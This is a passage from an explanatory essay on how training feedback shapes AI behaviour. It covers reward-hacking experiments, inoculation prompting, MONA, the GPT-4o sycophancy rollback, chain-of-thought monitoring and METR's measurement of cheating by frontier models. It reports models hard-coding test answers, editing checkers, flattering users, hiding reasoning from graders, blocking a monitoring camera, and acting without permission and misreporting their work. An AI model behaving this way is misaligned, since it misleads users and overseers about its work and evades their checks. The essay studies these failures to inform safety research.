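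Jia and colleagues also prove that, if a learner can try out many continuations, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal score for each step. The dog trainers' feedback roughly resembled this function. To estimate it, engineers could have a language model finish a half-written solution 100 times from just before a step and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first set succeed and 70 of the second, the step scores +0.3. This produces process feedback without human raters, but it rewards any step that makes success more likely, including cheating.

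### Rewarding honest code

Process feedback of this kind can't be better than the outcome scores behind it. But training on perfect outcome scores may still produce the wrong policy. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers reinforced only honest programs, yet the model became more likely to cheat.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems with a few tests for each, one of which was wrong. For instance, if a function was supposed to find the smallest number, the wrong test might require it to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails this test, but cheating by treating those particular numbers as a special case can pass it.

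The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and said that otherwise it would get no reward. It then cheated 28 per cent of the time. They had the model attempt each problem ten times, used an AI judge to discard the dishonest programs, and checked the rest by hand. This left 146 honest examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction to pass the tests by any means.

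After this training, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same type. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the model cheated less than before. Neither set of programs contained more cheating than the other.

The likely reason is that the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a structure to get round the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct function first. Such reasoning is a normal response to the instruction, but training without the instruction teaches the model to reason this way unprompted, and some of that reasoning later leads to cheating.

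Another possibility is that the text carried a hidden trace of the instruction that only the same model could pick up. The researchers tested this by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more after the training, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when the researchers kept the instruction during training, so a trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

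Readers of the post pointed out that the researchers had not tried training on the code alone, without the reasoning. This would be the best test of whether the reasoning taught the model to cheat. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

Raters who score each step might not have prevented the problem either. When one of the researchers read ten examples at random, seven looked innocent, one was borderline and two were suspicious. A rater who marks only incorrect steps might also have approved nearly everything, because noticing that a test is wrong is not a mistake.

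### Asking for the cheat

Models learned different lessons from the honest examples depending on the request that came with them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same effect to make bad examples less harmful. They trained a small language model on programs that all cheated by containing the expected answer to a test instead of computing it. In some versions, they added an instruction asking for this kind of cheating, such as a request for code that would work only on the given test. They removed the instruction before testing the model.

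The models trained with such instructions cheated less and wrote more correct programs than the model trained on the same examples with an ordinary request. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, although all the training examples showed cheating. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned useful things from the examples, such as how to write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse.

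This resembles the communicative account, in which a learner infers what the teacher means. Suppose a learner assigns a 10 per cent probability to its trainer wanting it to cheat in general. By its estimate, a trainer who wants this would approve of a cheating program 90 per cent of the time, and any other trainer would do so 10 per cent of the time. If the trainer asks for an ordinary program and approves of one that cheats, the probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent. But if the trainer asked for a cheating program, both types of trainer would approve of it, so the probability stays at 10 per cent. The request explains the approval, so the approval gives the learner no reason to cheat when nobody asks it to.

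This is only an analogy. Training makes the example's words more likely after the prompt, whether or not the model considers what the trainer wants. A prompt that already makes the model cheat leaves less for training to change. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best drew out the unwanted behaviour before training tended to give the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases they could measure.

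The effect can also depend on differences in wording that a learner who understood the message would probably ignore. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to praise users for correct arithmetic, which also made it agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this side effect much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

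Later experiments have repeated the main result on newer models. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained three models of about 30 billion parameters on cheating programs. To train the inoculated models in the table, they paired the cheating programs with a prompt that asked for cheating, and they included some honest examples under other prompts.

| Model | Cheating after ordinary training | Cheating after inoculation | Cheating after inoculation when asked to cheat | Cheating before any training when asked to cheat |
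|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The reduction is impressive, although the honest examples may account for some of it. After training, however, Qwen and OLMo cheated on request about twice as often as before, so a user could bring the behaviour back by typing the request. Africa and Holmes propose using an invented word that users can't type. This reduced cheating on request to 10 per cent in OLMo and 30 per cent in Qwen, but only to 74 per cent in Gemma.

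The method was less reliable for other behaviours. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 30 per cent of the time without inoculation and 18 per cent with it, but inoculation made no difference to OLMo. When the training examples were abusive replies from an online forum, OLMo became more abusive with inoculation than without it.

Most of these experiments train models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a request to cheat may lead it to discover more ways of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with two small models that could cheat by changing the program that checked their arithmetic. The models cheated nearly every time during training, when the prompt invited it, but hardly ever after the researchers removed the invitation. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection in reinforcement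 learning, and report that Anthropic has applied the method to reward hacking in its own reinforcement learning.

Engineers could also tell a model how somebody judged its work. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), each training example carries a label describing the evaluation behind it, so the model can learn to treat weak evaluations differently from strong ones. A label might record that the rater had seen only a log. This would be closer to the communicative account, since what a message means depends on what the sender knew. So far the evidence is two small experiments, which the researchers describe as proofs of concept.

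### Approving a plan in advance

A description can limit what a model learns from a bad score, but only if engineers know which behaviour to describe. Another approach is to keep results from influencing the score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that an overseer should score each action by how useful it looks for the future, before anyone knows how it turns out. This is like fining the delivery driver when she skips the brake check, instead of waiting for a crash.

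The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner chooses the action with the highest

score now + expected later scores

Under MONA, it chooses the action with the highest

score now + overseer's approval of the action

The learner is trained with a discount factor (γ) of zero, so it maximizes only the immediate reward for each step. It can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves each step.

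In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The tests earned a score for correctness but not thoroughness, and the program earned a score for how many of them it passed. As a made-up example, suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, but the program would score 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the total, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step scores 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the second step easier.

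The results matched this prediction. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were easy to pass and got high scores, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received exactly the same feedback, but it got lower scores and wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant it. The model lost points if the summary mentioned the applicant's nationality. But the researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never mentioned nationality but hinted at it through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's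 identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The main objection to scoring a model on its method is that penalising the reasoning a rater can see may teach the model to hide that reasoning instead of changing it. The loan experiment probably isn't an example of this, although it looks like one. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hinted at nationality without naming it. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before the training.

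Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring the summary by its result instead of the overseer's judgment. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the summary's score depended on whether the decision was right. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, even though it was still short-sighted. Step scores derived from outcomes, like those in the example of the 100 continuations, can therefore reward the same tricks as outcome feedback, even though they look like process feedback. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight to the hindsight feedback that helped the shopping chatbots. However, those chatbots misled customers within a single conversation, while MONA addresses cheating over several steps.

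MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. A model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or flatter a user into giving a high rating. MONA also relies on the overseer to recognise a useful action when it happens. In a third experiment, a simple computer-controlled agent had to push a box into a hole, and could earn extra points by blocking the monitoring camera with a second box. The short-sighted agent never blocked the camera, but it failed to complete the task when the researchers added enough error to the overseer's approval. An agent that looked a few steps ahead could still complete it without cheating.

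Even a careful overseer may reject plans that are better than they look. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning perfectly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. Where the score may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high score could be either brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to watch the systems of early 2025 more closely for reward hacking, and to keep MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer judge by their results.

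## Records of deployed AI systems

Companies that sell AI systems change many things at once and then release the result to millions of people. Their published records show what feedback does under ordinary working conditions, but they are poor evidence of which feedback caused which effect. Researchers in the experiments on results and method could change one thing at a time, though usually on small models and well-defined tasks.

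### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls AI systems sycophantic when they seek approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

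OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, described the training in more detail.

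During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press under a reply. (In its first account, OpenAI had described such ratings as a normal part of its training. It didn't explain how the new signal differed from earlier uses.)

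OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a user plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can either warn him or encourage him.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Warns him | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cheers him on | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings make up a share w of the total score, the warning is ahead by

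0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

which is positive only while w is below one third. Now suppose that engineers are considering two changes, each of which transfers 20 per cent of the total from the primary signal to a signal that favours cheering as strongly as user ratings do. With either change alone, the warning still wins by 0.08. With both, it loses by 0.04, and training starts to favour the flattering answer. OpenAI often tests minor adjustments separately before it combines them, and it reports that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

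### Rating the reply

Thumbs ratings apply to the output, one of the four things a rater might penalise. A user who likes the reply about the restaurant will probably rate it straight away, long before the restaurant succeeds or fails. He doesn't know that the model would have been just as enthusiastic if he had planned to keep his money in the bank.

The people who tried the shopping chatbots were in a similar position until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI's first remedy, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, would bring the ratings closer to the real effects of the chatbot's answers. Luck would largely average out across the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. A worse problem than luck is that people may stay satisfied with advice that harmed them, or may never trace the harm to the chatbot. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training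 on users' ratings.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well in this test for the same reason it had done well in training. The test helped OpenAI find out whether users liked the update, which is different from whether it was good for them.

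The offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, also looked good in general, but none of those used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. The best warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch. They felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, although some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

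The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. A later case suggests that bad behaviour can now stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

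Tests still lag behind use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a long-running model saw kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. Here the company, rather than a model, learned from outcomes. As before, this is reasonable because nobody knew in advance which behaviour to look for.

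### Grading actions and reading thoughts

A *grader* is the person, fixed program or other AI model that scores a model's attempts during training. Graders can apply written principles or a fixed rule, or check a final result, and developers usually combine these methods.

Grading by written principles comes closest to policy-based punishment, because an answer can break a rule against flattery whether or not it harms the reader. But a principle influences the model only in proportion to its weight in the score. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025.

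A rule-based grader might check whether a program passes its unit tests, which are short automatic checks on parts of the code. Flattery can't sway such a grader, but it measures only whether the tests pass. In 2025 OpenAI reported on coding agents trained to make all the unit tests pass. During training, the agents discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of their training tasks. The report is one of the more direct records from a developer linking reward hacking to scoring by results.

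Even when an agent does not cheat, a good score does not show which policy it learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so both policies earned the same reward.

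OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases for AI. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding reward hacks and to tune graders to penalise models that try to hack their tests. A penalty for trying is policy-based because it applies even if the attempt fails.

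OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers, because penalising visible reasoning may teach a model to hide it. A teacher who wants to correct intentions must then work without what is often the best evidence of what the model intended.

Suppose the delivery driver writes in her diary that she skipped the brake check. If her employer fines her for the entry, she can avoid the next fine by checking the brakes or by leaving the entry out, and leaving it out is less work. An employer who never fines anyone over a diary can keep using the diaries to find out why vans crash. OpenAI has similarly chosen to penalise what the model does and to keep what the model writes to itself as evidence for a separate monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives as the reason that a model which states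 its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which leaves it out.

*Chain of thought* monitoring works only if the reasoning can contain things that the output doesn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that the reasoning may reveal an intent to misbehave even when training explicitly rewards outputs that don't show it. But developers can't fully protect the reasoning from training. Reinforcement makes all the text that led to a high score more likely, including the reasoning. And if a developer used the monitor to find cheating and then dropped those attempts from the training data, the model would be rewarded only for attempts with innocent-looking reasoning, which would also penalise reasoning that reveals cheating.

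Removing the opportunity to cheat avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI wants to use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that models could exploit.

Companies don't always manage to follow such a rule. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes several lapses at another developer, Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error affecting three models exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function, and nobody noticed for a long time. Redwood could criticise these lapses because Anthropic had disclosed them, so their disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic was more careless than its competitors. We also don't know how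 much the exposure changed the models' reasoning.

### When a cheat counts as a success

Whether people judge results or methods also affects how they measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

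METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallowed. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
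| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. To see why, suppose that a model tries a long task ten times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if we exclude the cheating attempts (two of five), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent. If the rate is still above 50 per cent on the longest tasks, METR can only estimate the horizon by extrapolating beyond them.

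None of the three methods measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model would otherwise have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, so it isn't a fixed trait of the model.

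An earlier case separates method from result even more clearly. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a model tried to read answers to a task that weren't there. Judged by results, it had done nothing wrong, much like the would-be poisoner whose poppy seeds were harmless. METR counted the attempt as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit by reward hacking in training. This is a plausible guess, but METR had observed only the model's behaviour, not its training.

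METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported the misbehavior. It gave part of the credit to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have become more honest or may have learned to avoid detection, and that pre-release tests can't distinguish between the two.

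### Company records and causes

Developers decide which incidents to report and how to describe them. Outside testers may also need a developer's approval to publish their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

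In November 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders more access by signing agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and training from inside the company. Among other things, Apollo will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms and welcomes the arrangement, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access pledged by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

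Even full access to the records would not show why GPT-4o became sycophantic, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback from users, its memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that these changes may have contributed in combination. The A/B test compared the whole update with the previous version, so it could not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

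To isolate the effect of that signal, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it and change nothing else. The changes may have mattered only in combination, so a full test of just the three OpenAI named would need 2³ = 8 versions of the model, each trained and tested in the same way. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines recommend similar tests for serious incidents. As 卜 reports, investigators should remove parts of the training or resample from it to find the root cause, and the company should publish what they find. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them.
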